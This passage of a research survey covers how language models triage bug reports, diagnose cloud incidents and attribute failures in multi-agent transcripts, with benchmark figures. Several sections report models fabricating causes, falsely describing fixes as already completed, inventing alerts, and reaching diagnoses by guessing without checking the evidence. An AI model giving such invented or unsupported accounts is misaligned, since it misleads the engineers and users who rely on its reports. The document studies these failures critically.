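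Between 31% and 57% of the replies failed, depending on the model and its tools. BERTScore, a similarity score, did not show these differences. Every model averaged 0.81 or 0.82 on it, although the judge's success rates for the six models without extra tools ranged from 42.9% to 64.9%.

Success also varied by the type of problem. GPT-5.4 succeeded 88.9% of the time when the software was working as designed, but only 19.4% of the time when a newer version had already fixed the problem, although there were 12 such reports. The right answer in those cases depends on release history, which a user's report seldom includes.

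Gön and colleagues do not count invented and generic replies separately, but their published examples include both. The table summarizes three of these examples, and its last column uses the definitions of error given earlier.

| Brave issue | Model's reply | Maintainer's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34522: uneven margin around a sidebar button | The margin is intentional and follows the design specification | A newer version fixes it | Fabrication |
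| 31299: higher memory use on a blank page | Please send detailed steps to reproduce the problem | A new security protection uses the extra memory, which is a reasonable trade-off | Generic advice |
| 23741: a problem with a cryptocurrency wallet | Please send steps, expected behavior and observed behavior | Check for multiple wallet extensions and set the default wallet | Generic advice |

The grading was fairly tolerant of generic advice. For issue 31299, the researchers present another reply as good. It attributed the memory use to "recent features or underlying Chromium updates" and told the user to do nothing. The conclusion was right, but the explanation would fit almost any increase in memory use and left out the security protection. In another 21 of the 159 cases, nobody could reproduce the problem, and the maintainers typically asked for more details. A model could succeed in those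 cases with the same request that failed in the table.

The judge was also one of the models being tested, and the researchers call for human evaluation of such replies in future work. The 68.9% is therefore best read as the share of replies that a model rated equivalent to the maintainers' answer, not the share that would have solved a user's problem.

Of the 302 reports, 60 (19.9%) turned out to be real defects that Brave had labeled as invalid. The researchers did not ask the models to answer these, so the results don't show how often a model would have wrongly told those users that the browser was working as designed. They recommend that support staff review replies before anyone sends them, or that a system pass uncertain cases to a person.

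### AI-written claims that maintainers rejected

The closest evidence on AI products comes from Liu and colleagues, who studied 101 projects, including frameworks for building agents. They followed 120,918 bug reports opened between January 2024 and September 2026 and looked at how maintainers responded to material that its authors had openly described as AI-generated. They found only 265 such items. In the table below, a reproducer is code or a set of steps that triggers the bug.

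| Material | AI-generated items | Rejected if AI-generated | Rejected otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducers | 34 | 23.5% | 5.1% |
| Technical claims | 148 | 59.5% | 54.7% |
| Proposed fixes | 83 | 54.2% | 49.8% |

The gap in rejection rates is large only for reproducers, where it is based on 8 rejections out of 34. Maintainers also rejected about half of the claims and fixes in the comparison group, so a high rejection rate is not unique to AI. That group may include undisclosed AI-written material, which would make the gaps look smaller. A language model classified the maintainers' responses, and people resolved the cases where a second model disagreed. The rates combine all the projects, so there is no separate figure for agent frameworks.

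Liu and colleagues rated 50.7% of reports involving AI as highly complete, against 33.8% of the others. But after allowing for differences between projects and periods, they found no significant difference in how often maintainers confirmed the bug. Across all reports that received a verdict, maintainers confirmed 60.3% of the highly complete ones and 48.9% of those rated medium for completeness. Reports had about twice the odds of being confirmed when AI had helped to reproduce the failure, but using AI to write the report made no clear difference.

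Newer models may be doing better. Among AI-involved reports that received a verdict, the share confirmed as valid rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter. Over the same period, the share without a clear verdict grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026, so some of the improvement could come from a change in which reports maintainers judged.

Maintainers now use AI to answer reports as well. AI was involved in 0.07% of their replies in 2024 and 3.40% in the first nine months of 2026, most often to investigate code or recommend a fix. Liu and colleagues counted these replies but did not assess their quality.

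## Causes and fixes proposed for cloud incidents

When a cloud service fails, engineers need to find the cause and a mitigation quickly. Researchers first tested language models on this task by giving them a short description of an incident, and later let agents search the failed system's records. The incidents come from ordinary cloud software, so the results are indirect evidence about AI failures. But the research includes a hand count of the causes and fixes that models invented, and several newer studies checked whether the agent had looked at the evidence for its answer.

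### Diagnosis from a title and a summary

A 2023 Microsoft study, *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, set the pattern for the early tests. The researchers gave models the title and summary that someone had entered when an incident began, and asked for the cause and the mitigation steps. They tested models from the GPT-3 family and Codex, which was then a code-writing model, not an agent. The incidents were private, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

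CloudIR-Bench, which Tran and colleagues published in October 2026, uses much the same design with public data. It contains 950 incident reports from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and the 911 causes and 832 mitigations that the companies' engineers described afterwards. The researchers deleted sentences that revealed the cause or the fix, then had GPT-4.1 summarize the rest. The eight models had to propose a mitigation as well as a cause. The smallest had 8 billion parameters and the newest was GPT-5.2.

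For a hand check, the researchers drew 25 incidents from each of the five sources and compared three models' answers with the engineers' accounts. The models were GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. That makes 375 causes and 375 mitigations. (The paper's text gives the total as 700, but its tables add up to 750.)

| Result of the hand check | Causes | Mitigations |
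|---|---|---|
| Correct and precise | 7 (1.9%) | 8 (2.1%) |
| Correct but imprecise | 90 (24.0%) | 82 (21.9%) |
| Correct overall, with a factual error | 2 (0.5%) | 7 (1.9%) |
| Wrong, with a factual error | 84 (22.4%) | 177 (47.2%) |
| Wrong, with faulty reasoning | 73 (19.5%) | 29 (7.7%) |
| Wrong in some other way | 103 (27.5%) | 66 (17.6%) |
| No answer, for lack of evidence | 16 (4.3%) | 6 (1.6%) |

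About 26% of the causes and 26% of the mitigations were correct, but hardly any were precise. About 23% of the causes and 49% of the mitigations contained factual errors, combining the two rows that report them. The models abstained on only about 4% of causes and 2% of mitigations.

The fabrication rates are approximate, because the checkers compared each answer with the engineers' account and not with the summary the model had read. A wrong guess about a memory leak might count as a factual error, as faulty reasoning or as "other", depending on the checker. "Other" is the largest group of wrong causes, although Tran and colleagues write that hallucinations and faulty reasoning dominate the errors. The rate of correct mitigations may also be too low, because an outage often has more than one workable fix and an answer had to match the one the engineers chose.

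A more basic problem is that the researchers removed the cause from the summary. An engineer who read only that customers could not attach files would not know why either. The 26% therefore shows how often a plausible guess is right, but little about how well the models reason from evidence. The low rate of abstention is more informative about the models, since a model can decline to answer however little evidence it has. In this test, though, abstaining counted as a wrong answer.

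### A generic answer with a good score

For five and a half hours on 18 July 2022, Google Cloud and Google Workspace customers could not attach files to support cases. Google's engineers traced the problem to a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests across servers. They switched off the attachment feature and reversed the change.

One model in the CloudIR-Bench test wrote that a file upload failure was "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database", which covers most parts of a web application. For the mitigation, it wrote that the incident was resolved by identifying the root cause, implementing a fix, updating users and conducting a post-mortem. The whole answer would fit a different outage if "file upload" were replaced with "login". The mitigation is also partly invented, because the model described these steps as already completed,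 but none of them appeared in the summary.

Tran and colleagues present this as a wrong answer with high scores but do not report the scores. ROUGE-L for the cause is easy to calculate by hand. The engineers' version has 23 words and the model's has 39. The longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order is the eight-word "file upload due to the service users files".

- Precision: 8/39 = 0.21
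- Recall: 8/23 = 0.35
- F1: 2 × 8 / (39 + 23) = 0.26

No model averaged above 0.17 on causes from any of the five sources, so this wrong answer scored well above the typical answer. Most of the shared words describe the symptom, and "service" matches only because the faulty component is called the Global Service Load Balancer.

BERTScore did no better at picking out correct mitigations. In the hand check, GPT-4.1 had 49 correct mitigations out of 125 and Qwen3-32B had 28. Yet Qwen3-32B had a slightly higher BERTScore averaged over the five sources, 78.0 compared with 77.8 for GPT-4.1.

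"Imprecise" is the category in the hand check closest to generic advice, but only partly overlaps with it. Tran and colleagues call an answer imprecise if it has the right meaning but lacks details. For the July outage, "a configuration change broke file uploads" would probably be imprecise, but it would send an engineer straight to the list of recent changes. The model's actual answer was generic and wrong, so it belongs in one of the error rows. The imprecise answers, 24% of causes and 22% of mitigations, therefore include some useful advice and exclude generic advice that was wrong.

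### Adding similar past incidents

One possible remedy is to show the model how engineers solved similar problems before. Tran and colleagues set aside 70% of each source's incidents as examples and tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 on the other 30%, adding the five most similar examples to each prompt. The table compares GPT-4.1's scores with and without the examples.

| Task and source | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
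|---|---|---|
| Causes, Azure | 14.9 → 15.6 | 81.7 → 82.4 |
| Causes, Google Cloud | 14.4 → 12.3 | 81.0 → 81.1 |
| Causes, GitHub | 11.5 → 12.1 | 79.8 → 80.9 |
| Mitigations, Azure | 10.9 → 14.1 | 78.4 → 80.8 |
| Mitigations, Google Cloud | 10.2 → 12.1 | 77.6 → 79.6 |
| Mitigations, GitHub | 8.8 → 14.2 | 76.9 → 80.3 |

The examples helped more with mitigations than with causes. Tran and colleagues suggest that past incidents give clearer guidance about what to do. This is plausible because engineers often reuse fixes, such as reversing a recent change. But a model could also raise these scores just by copying GitHub engineers' writing style. Nobody checked the new answers by hand, so the number of correct ones may not have changed. The scores without examples also appear to cover all the incidents, not just the 30% used in the second test.

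Adding more text about the current incident has not reliably helped either. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) tested an agent with retrieval tools on incidents from a large company, and adding the discussions attached to the incident reports did not significantly improve performance. The researchers also pointed out that earlier systems could not collect the logs, measurements or database records that an engineer would check.

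### Agents that search the system's records

Engineers call these records telemetry. Metrics are regular measurements, such as processor load, and logs are messages that programs write as they run. A request trace records one request's path through a system's services, and is different from an agent's transcript.

OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, made telemetry search a standard test. It has 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online market, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. An agent has to identify one or more of the faulty component, the time the fault began and the cause. The best model originally solved about 11%, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), a test of older diagnostic methods on language-model workloads. Later scores vary widely. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9% but includes no other models. The agent built around a model can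 also affect the score as much as the model does.

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues ran OpenRCA's own agent with five different models. In this agent, a controller decides what to look for, and an executor writes and runs the code that searches the telemetry. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 12.5% of the cases, and the other four models solved between 3.9% and 8.4%.

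The researchers then used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for errors in all 1,675 transcripts, and people verified the classifications. In 71.2% of runs, the controller read a meaning into the data that was not there. In 63.9%, the agent skipped a relevant component or measurement, and in 39.9% it mistook a symptom for the cause.

Better instructions did not stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misreading the data, which was the main problem. On 70 of the bank's incidents, Kim and colleagues told the model to form explicit hypotheses for every type of measurement. It searched more widely but misread the data about as often as before. When they warned it about the most common mistakes, it acknowledged the warnings but still made the same mistakes.

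Kim and colleagues conclude that the shared agent design is mainly at fault, since every model made these errors. Their evidence is good for communication errors, which fell by up to 15 percentage points when the controller could see the executor's code and full output. The evidence is weaker for misread data, because all five models ran in the same agent and a weakness common to the models would have produced the same result.

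Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tried to isolate the model's reasoning by removing most of the search. They gave the model a list of alerts converted from the telemetry and a map of the system's services and machines. The model had to propose three ranked hypotheses, each with a component, a type of fault and the path by which the fault spread. The tests used 152 faults from the MicroSS system and 148 from OpenRCA's Market system.

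The study tested six open models, ranging in size from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) to Command R+ (104 billion). Some runs gave the model everything at once and asked for an answer. In others, the model used tools to explore the map, either one step at a time (a method called ReAct) or after making a plan. The 48,000 tests took 228 days of computing time.

The models did poorly even with the alerts already prepared. Qwen 3 32B did best. At least one of its three hypotheses had both the right component and the right fault type in 36% of the MicroSS runs and 9% of the market runs, while random guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%. Exploring the map made the proposed paths more realistic for some models but seldom improved the diagnosis. When the models had to plan first, Qwen 3 4B failed to complete 87.3% of its runs and Llama 3.2 77.3%.

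Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of alert at a time. Without metrics, the models were usually 7 to 15 percentage points worse at finding the faulty component. Without logs, they were up to 13 points worse at naming the type of fault. But withholding request traces often improved the diagnosis, by as much as 7 points. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and they led the models to focus on calls between services rather than other connections, such as which services shared a machine.

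The researchers defined 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 transcripts. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its judgments and agreed closely (kappa 0.92). The average transcript had about five kinds of failure. The most common group was poorly supported claims, including invented alerts, weak evidence and effects that came before their supposed causes.

Some reasoning failures predicted a wrong answer much better than others. Correct answers were at least 45% less common when a model settled on one hypothesis too early, repeated itself without progress, chose its evidence arbitrarily or kept a belief that later evidence had contradicted. This is a correlation, and hard cases may cause both the reasoning failure and the wrong answer.

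Transcripts that relied on weak evidence were more often correct. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to requiring three hypotheses every time. A model with one good explanation had to invent two more, and a transcript counted as correct if any of the three was right. A triage tool that always lists several possible causes could give bad advice for the same reason, even when it has found the right cause.

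### Right answers without the decisive check

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how often AI agents reach a correct diagnosis by guessing. They deliberately caused 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration applications, a shop called OnlineBoutique and a larger ticketing system called TrainTicket. Both ran on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a group of machines. After confirming each fault, the researchers saved the output of 12 diagnostic tools, so every agent could investigate the same failure and choose which outputs to examine.

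For each case, annotators listed the facts needed to confirm the cause, the different ways to establish each fact, and any order the facts had to follow. Two auditors reviewed every list. A diagnosis is correct if it identifies the right component and fault type, and its evidence is complete if the agent established all the facts on at least one acceptable route.

A Kubernetes service uses labels to find the programs it should send traffic to. In one OnlineBoutique case, the shipping service was looking for the label "shipping_service" and found nothing, because the program's label was "shippingservice". The agent correctly reported a mismatch, but it inferred this from the service's setting and never looked at the program's label.

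In another case, the product catalog's response time had risen from about 2 milliseconds to about 4 seconds. The code contained an instruction to wait three seconds, and the agent correctly diagnosed an artificial delay without opening the code. The benchmark made this easier by giving agents a list of allowed fault types that includes "artificial delay". A developer would still have to find the line to remove.

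The test covered eleven models. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on OnlineBoutique, with 78% of diagnoses correct, compared with an average of 59% for all eleven. GPT-5 was the most accurate on TrainTicket, with 68%, compared with an average of 49%. GPT-5 also scored 68% on OnlineBoutique, but nearly half of its correct answers there (33.1% of all cases) and more than two-fifths of those on TrainTicket (29.4% of all cases) came with incomplete evidence.

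These figures could be too high if the annotators missed some valid routes. To check, Wang and colleagues read 100 transcripts from three models in which the answer was right but the evidence was incomplete. In 73, the agent stopped at a telling log message without checking the setting or state behind it. In 22, it guessed while other explanations were still possible. Only 5 used valid evidence that the annotators had not listed.

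Other studies have found the same gap with different methods. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on 500 failures whose path through the system was known. The models named at least one service that was at fault in 76.0% of cases, but could connect it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. They found the exact set of causes in just 20.7%, so benchmarks that give credit for naming one correct service may overstate how well models diagnose failures. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 transcripts and found that agents that located the fault often failed to work out how it spread, particularly the links between affected services.

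During an outage, a good guess may be all an engineer needs, especially if the fix is easy to reverse. But guessing works best when the fault is fairly obvious. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the faults that the researchers classed as easy and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The hard faults were slowdowns in which every service could look healthy, and the best model solved 29% of them. A team that tried GPT-5 on easy cases and looked only at its answers would have had no warning that it would fail on the hard ones.

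Agents also sometimes collect the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. Qwen3-14B did this in 21.7% of the OnlineBoutique cases and 18.1% of the TrainTicket cases. Wang and colleagues describe agents that blamed a service for database errors when it was only reporting them. An agent may also test a connection on the wrong port and treat the failure as a symptom of the outage. This mistake is particularly hard to spot afterwards because the transcript shows a real failed test that supports the diagnosis.

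### Missing evidence and misread evidence

These errors need different fixes. If the data contain no evidence of the cause, a better model cannot find it, and someone has to supply more data. If the evidence is there but the agent misreads it, more data may make the results worse, as request traces did in the study by Riddell and colleagues.

Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tried to tell these apart with GPT-5.2 and part of OpenRCA's market data. Their system first extracted the unusual measurements from each 30-minute period, and asked the model for a diagnosis. It fully solved 12 of 70 cases, although the faulty component had unusual measurements in 69 of them. In 65 cases, some of those measurements were within a minute of the true start of the fault.

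The extracted data usually included a trace of the fault, but this does not prove that the data were sufficient, because other components may have looked just as abnormal. Gopal and Krishnan had GPT-5.2 work backward from the known answer to see whether a chain of evidence led to it, and two engineers largely agreed with its judgments on a sample. But the engineers also knew the answer, which makes such a chain easier to find.

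The researchers learned more by keeping the evidence fixed and changing the instructions. A model reviewed its own diagnoses from one installation of the market system, along with the correct answers, and wrote rules about which measurements indicate which fault. The researchers then applied the rules to 78 cases from a second installation. They also tested a standard five-step procedure for working through the evidence.

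| Instructions to GPT-5.2 | Cases solved, of 78 |
|---|---|
| Five-step procedure, no rules | 11 |
| Procedure, with rules written from the names of the faults and measurements alone | 15 |
| Procedure, with hand-written rules | 19 |
| Procedure, with rules learned from the first installation | 28 |
| No procedure and no rules | 22 |
| No procedure, with the learned rules | 33 |

The learned rules raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 28 with the same model and measurements. This is the only difference in the table that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The improvement suggests that GPT-5.2 lacked information about this particular system, such as which measurement changes when a disk is overloaded. A general-purpose model, like a newly hired engineer, would not have that information.

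The procedure may have done harm, though that result is less certain. One of its steps was to prefer the component that had behaved abnormally first, but the 30-minute periods often seem to have begun with the remains of an earlier fault. With this step, 53% of the start times the model gave were at the very edge of the period. When the researchers deleted only this step, that share fell to 15%, the typical error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34, and the model solved 19 cases instead of 11.

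Written troubleshooting rules made a similar difference to an older model, DeepSeek-V3. Gopal and Krishnan report that RCAFlow, a system using that model, solved between 34% and 47% of cases in OpenRCA's three datasets with the rules, and between 10% and 16% without them. OpenRCA scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing which rules each agent received.

Knowledge from past cases helps only if it applies to the new one. Wang and colleagues gave three cheaper models successful GPT-5 transcripts from cases with similar symptoms. The models' average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on OnlineBoutique but fell from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. They point out that the same symptoms can have different causes, so a retrieved example may lead the agent to the wrong cause.

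*Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) found that Qwen3.7-Plus had considered the true cause in at least 84% of the runs in which it blamed the wrong component. When it found the right component, it often named the fault after its most obvious symptom. The researchers suggest that capable models would benefit more from tools that look for evidence against a hypothesis than from tools that add more analysis.

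The harness can affect how much evidence a model collects and how accurate its diagnosis is. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in several harnesses, allowing up to 50 diagnostic tool calls in each. With a simple ReAct loop, the model collected complete evidence in 68% of the OnlineBoutique cases and 38% of the TrainTicket cases. With the Codex harness, those figures rose to 83% and 81%. Accuracy rose by less, from 81% to 86% on OnlineBoutique and from 55% to 67% on TrainTicket. The Codex runs on OnlineBoutique also used more than twice as many tokens.

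### What carries over to AI services

An AI service runs on the same kind of infrastructure as other cloud services and can fail in the same ways. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure-related problems were the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. The results above are therefore probably a fair guide to failures in AI services such as a bad configuration change or a lost database connection. They may not carry over fully even to these failures, because the same study found that the time needed to mitigate incidents differed significantly between language-model services and other cloud services.

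The results are much weaker evidence about failures in what a model writes. An agent looking at processor load or response times would probably have seen nothing wrong when a bug made Codex switch languages mid-sentence. Riddell and colleagues started every test with a list of alerts, and Wang and colleagues rejected faults that did not produce stable, diagnosable symptoms. A drop in the quality of a model's answers may not trigger alerts or produce symptoms of that kind.

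The habit of stopping early is likely to matter for AI failures too. In the invented report about the coding agent, a diagnostic agent might read that the work restarted after compression and conclude that compression had dropped the edits. That would be correct, but the diagnostic agent would have given the same answer if the edits had survived compression and the model had ignored them. It would have to read the compressed text to know which had happened, much as the agent in the shipping case needed to look at the second label.

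There is less evidence on fixes than on causes. The agent benchmarks tested only diagnosis, while Tran and colleagues compared proposed mitigations with the ones engineers had described. None of these researchers applied a model's proposed fix to a running system to see whether it worked.

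## Finding the faulty step in an agent's transcript

The cloud studies tested AI agents on failures of ordinary software. Since 2025, researchers have also gathered direct evidence by testing how well language models diagnose failures of other AI agents. In this task, known as failure attribution, the model receives the transcript of a failed run and must identify where the run went wrong. Most of the transcripts come from multi-agent systems, in which agents with different jobs, such as planning or searching the web, exchange messages. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that one failure attribution test begins with a run that has already failed, so it cannot show whether a model would have noticed a silent error.

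### Agent accuracy and step accuracy

Most studies use a definition from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) explains that, under this definition, an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. The correct answer is the earliest decisive error and the agent that made it.

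Researchers score the two parts separately. Over *N* transcripts, with 1[...] equal to 1 when the two sides match and 0 when they don't:

Agent accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[predicted agent = true agent]

Step accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[predicted step = true step]

In the following invented transcript, a user wants to know what a museum visit will cost for four adults.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
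| 1 | Planner | Asks the Researcher to find the adult ticket price, and to check it again before the answer goes out |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens a page that lists €18 for adults and €12 for students, and reports an adult price of €12 |
| 3 | Calculator | Multiplies €12 by four and gets €48 |
| 4 | Researcher | Looks at the page again and confirms €12 |
| 5 | Planner | Tells the user that the visit will cost €48 |

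The right total is €72, and the earliest decisive error is at step 2. Suppose a model blames the Researcher for step 4. It gets full marks for identifying the agent but none for the step. The answer has some merit, since a proper check at step 4 would also have saved the run. But a developer who relied on it would work on the second check and might never look at the original misreading.

A model that picked a step at random would be right one time in five here. Who&When has one set of transcripts averaging 9 steps and another averaging 29. Random guesses would find the faulty step in roughly 11% of transcripts in the first set and 3% in the second, or slightly more, because guesses succeed more often on the shortest transcripts in each set.

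### Results from 2025

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by two systems built on GPT-4o. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), these were CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, and Magentic-One, which has a fixed team. The benchmark's creators tried three ways of finding the error:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step.
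- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and says whether it contains the decisive error. The search ends at the first yes, so the model never sees what happened afterwards.
- **Binary search.** The model says which half of the transcript contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. A 29-step transcript takes about five rounds, but a wrong choice in the first round rules out the right answer.

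*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that studied issue trackers, compares its results with those from 2025. In the 2025 results, reading the whole transcript at once identified the right agent in 51.1–54.3% of cases and the right step in 12.5–13.5%. That step accuracy is close to guessing on the shorter transcripts. The step-by-step method had the highest step accuracy. *AgenTracer* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models from that period were generally less than 10% accurate. Its 8-billion-parameter model, trained on replayed and deliberately damaged runs, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18%.

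*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task. Annotators marked 841 errors, including minor ones, in 148 transcripts of agents that answered research questions or fixed bugs. The model had to find every error and give its type and location. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a joint accuracy of 11% on type and location (18% for the research questions and 5% for the bug fixes). Its accuracy on location alone was 55% for the research questions.

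Transcript length was one reason for the low scores. The average bug-fixing transcript had more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process that set. Accuracy also fell as transcripts got longer. Nearly every model scored zero on context-handling failures, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.18. This category is the closest to the invented report in which compression removed the record of seven edits.

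### The same methods with newer models

Those models are now several generations old. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models by prompting them on part of Who&When, apparently with the step-by-step method.

| Model | Shorter: agent | Shorter: step | Longer: agent | Longer: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
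| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

On the shorter transcripts, these models found the right step in 43–52% of cases. In 2025, the reported figure for reading everything at once was 12.5–13.5%, but the step-by-step method did better even then, so the real improvement is smaller than the difference between these figures. On the longer transcripts, step accuracy was 7 to 26 percentage points lower. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 shorter and 28 longer transcripts, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column is a single transcript. Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 longer transcripts and the right step in 10. In the other 13 of those 23,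 it blamed the right agent for the wrong step, as in the museum example.

Other recent models did less well with the 2025 methods. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, ran all three on the full 184 transcripts with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and compared them with a method of their own. These are the results for GLM-5.2:

| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
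|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

Reading everything at once scores poorly in the second column but respectably in the third, because in more than a quarter of the transcripts the model gave a step right next to the correct one. It may have miscounted the steps. Guo and colleagues used a model that chooses from a list of steps instead of writing a number, and its all-at-once results work out to about 42% exact matches on the same 184 transcripts. The models also differ, though, so miscounting is only a possible explanation. An error of one step matters little to a developer who reads the neighboring steps. If such answers count as correct, DeFA's lead over the simplest method shrinks from 35 percentage points to 10.

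### What the transcript leaves out

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full text that each one received. Chen and colleagues judged that, without that text, a developer could not reliably find the fault in at least 21% of its transcripts. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures by CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent (a single agent that fixes bugs). It includes the prompts, the context passed to each agent, the tool logs and the system's configuration.

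The researchers then hid parts of this record from a diagnostic agent. In the table, "metadata" means information about the system as a whole, such as its design and the list of agents.

| What the diagnostic agent could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Only the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |

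Hiding the inputs reduced accuracy more than hiding the metadata, which fits the Codex case, where nobody could explain the agent's restart without the compressed text. The study's models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute figures are probably out of date, but newer models also can't read text that is missing from the transcript.

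TraceElephant also lets a diagnostic agent rerun the failed system from a suspect step and test whether a change there would have changed the outcome. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more transcripts out of 220, but agent accuracy hardly changed.

In all these tests, the diagnostic agent also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% and, with reruns, from 33.3% to 27.6%. The lower figures are a better guide to triage when the person reporting a failure knows only that the result was wrong.

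Early errors were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. Step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that late errors are easier to find because they often leave an obvious contradiction nearby.

### Following a mistake from step to step

DeFA and BLADE try to connect a visible symptom to its source. In DeFA, a model maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then lists suspicious steps, traces what each one relied on and what later relied on it, and uses the resulting map to choose the decisive error. In one Who&When transcript, an agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system answered that the rankings shared five films instead of six. The table from step 12 included *Demon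 Slayer*, so the fault was at step 16.

Knowing that one step used another does not settle which of them introduced the error. Guo and colleagues give the example of a program that correctly found the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. BLADE therefore checks how each agent used what it received:

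1. For each step, a model estimates which earlier steps it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. It picks at most two likely sources for each step and classifies how the step used them. The step may have used a source faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an old error or repaired one.
3. The model rereads the whole transcript with these findings attached and names the decisive step. It can still choose a step with no finding against it.

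Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Diagnosing all 1,228 transcripts in the study would cost about $1.90 at Jev's published price.

The information about dependencies helped little by itself, improving step accuracy on three of the four test sets and lowering it slightly on the fourth. Adding the findings about how agents used their sources raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four. Checking every pair of steps was no better than checking only the selected pairs on three of the sets, although it took four to eight times as many checks.

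### Planted errors

Most of BLADE's test cases came from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failed transcripts. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, so the faulty step is known from the start and people don't have to find it. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only the cases in which the inserted error turned success into failure, and it covers 18 kinds of error.

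The table gives step accuracy with Jev. The diagnosing model did not know the correct answers to the original tasks.

| Transcripts | Errors | All at once | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter | Natural | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Who&When, longer | Natural | 24.1% | 31.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 52.6% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 54.3% | 65.4% |

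BLADE's average gain was 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 8.6). On the longer natural transcripts, the gain was about four cases, and binary search did equally well. The researchers rebuilt the rival methods to run on Jev without free-text reasoning, so the ranking might differ with a general-purpose model.

Whether an error is natural or planted affects accuracy more than the choice between these two methods. On Magentic-One runs, the all-at-once method found 24.1% of natural errors and 78.7% of planted ones. Deng and colleagues saw a similar gap on mixed sets of text transcripts. Across their three models, the all-at-once method found the exact step for 15–18% of natural errors and 68–72% of planted ones, while DeFA found it for 49–53% of natural errors and 76–80% of planted ones. Even on planted errors, DeFA chose the right error type only 34–41% of the time.

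A planted error stands out because everything before it comes from a successful run. When BLADE flagged an agent's decision as introducing an error, that decision was the decisive one in 59.5% of cases on the planted Magentic-One runs, but in only 11.9% on the natural failures in Who&When. A natural failure usually contains other mistakes that look just as suspicious, some of them harmless.

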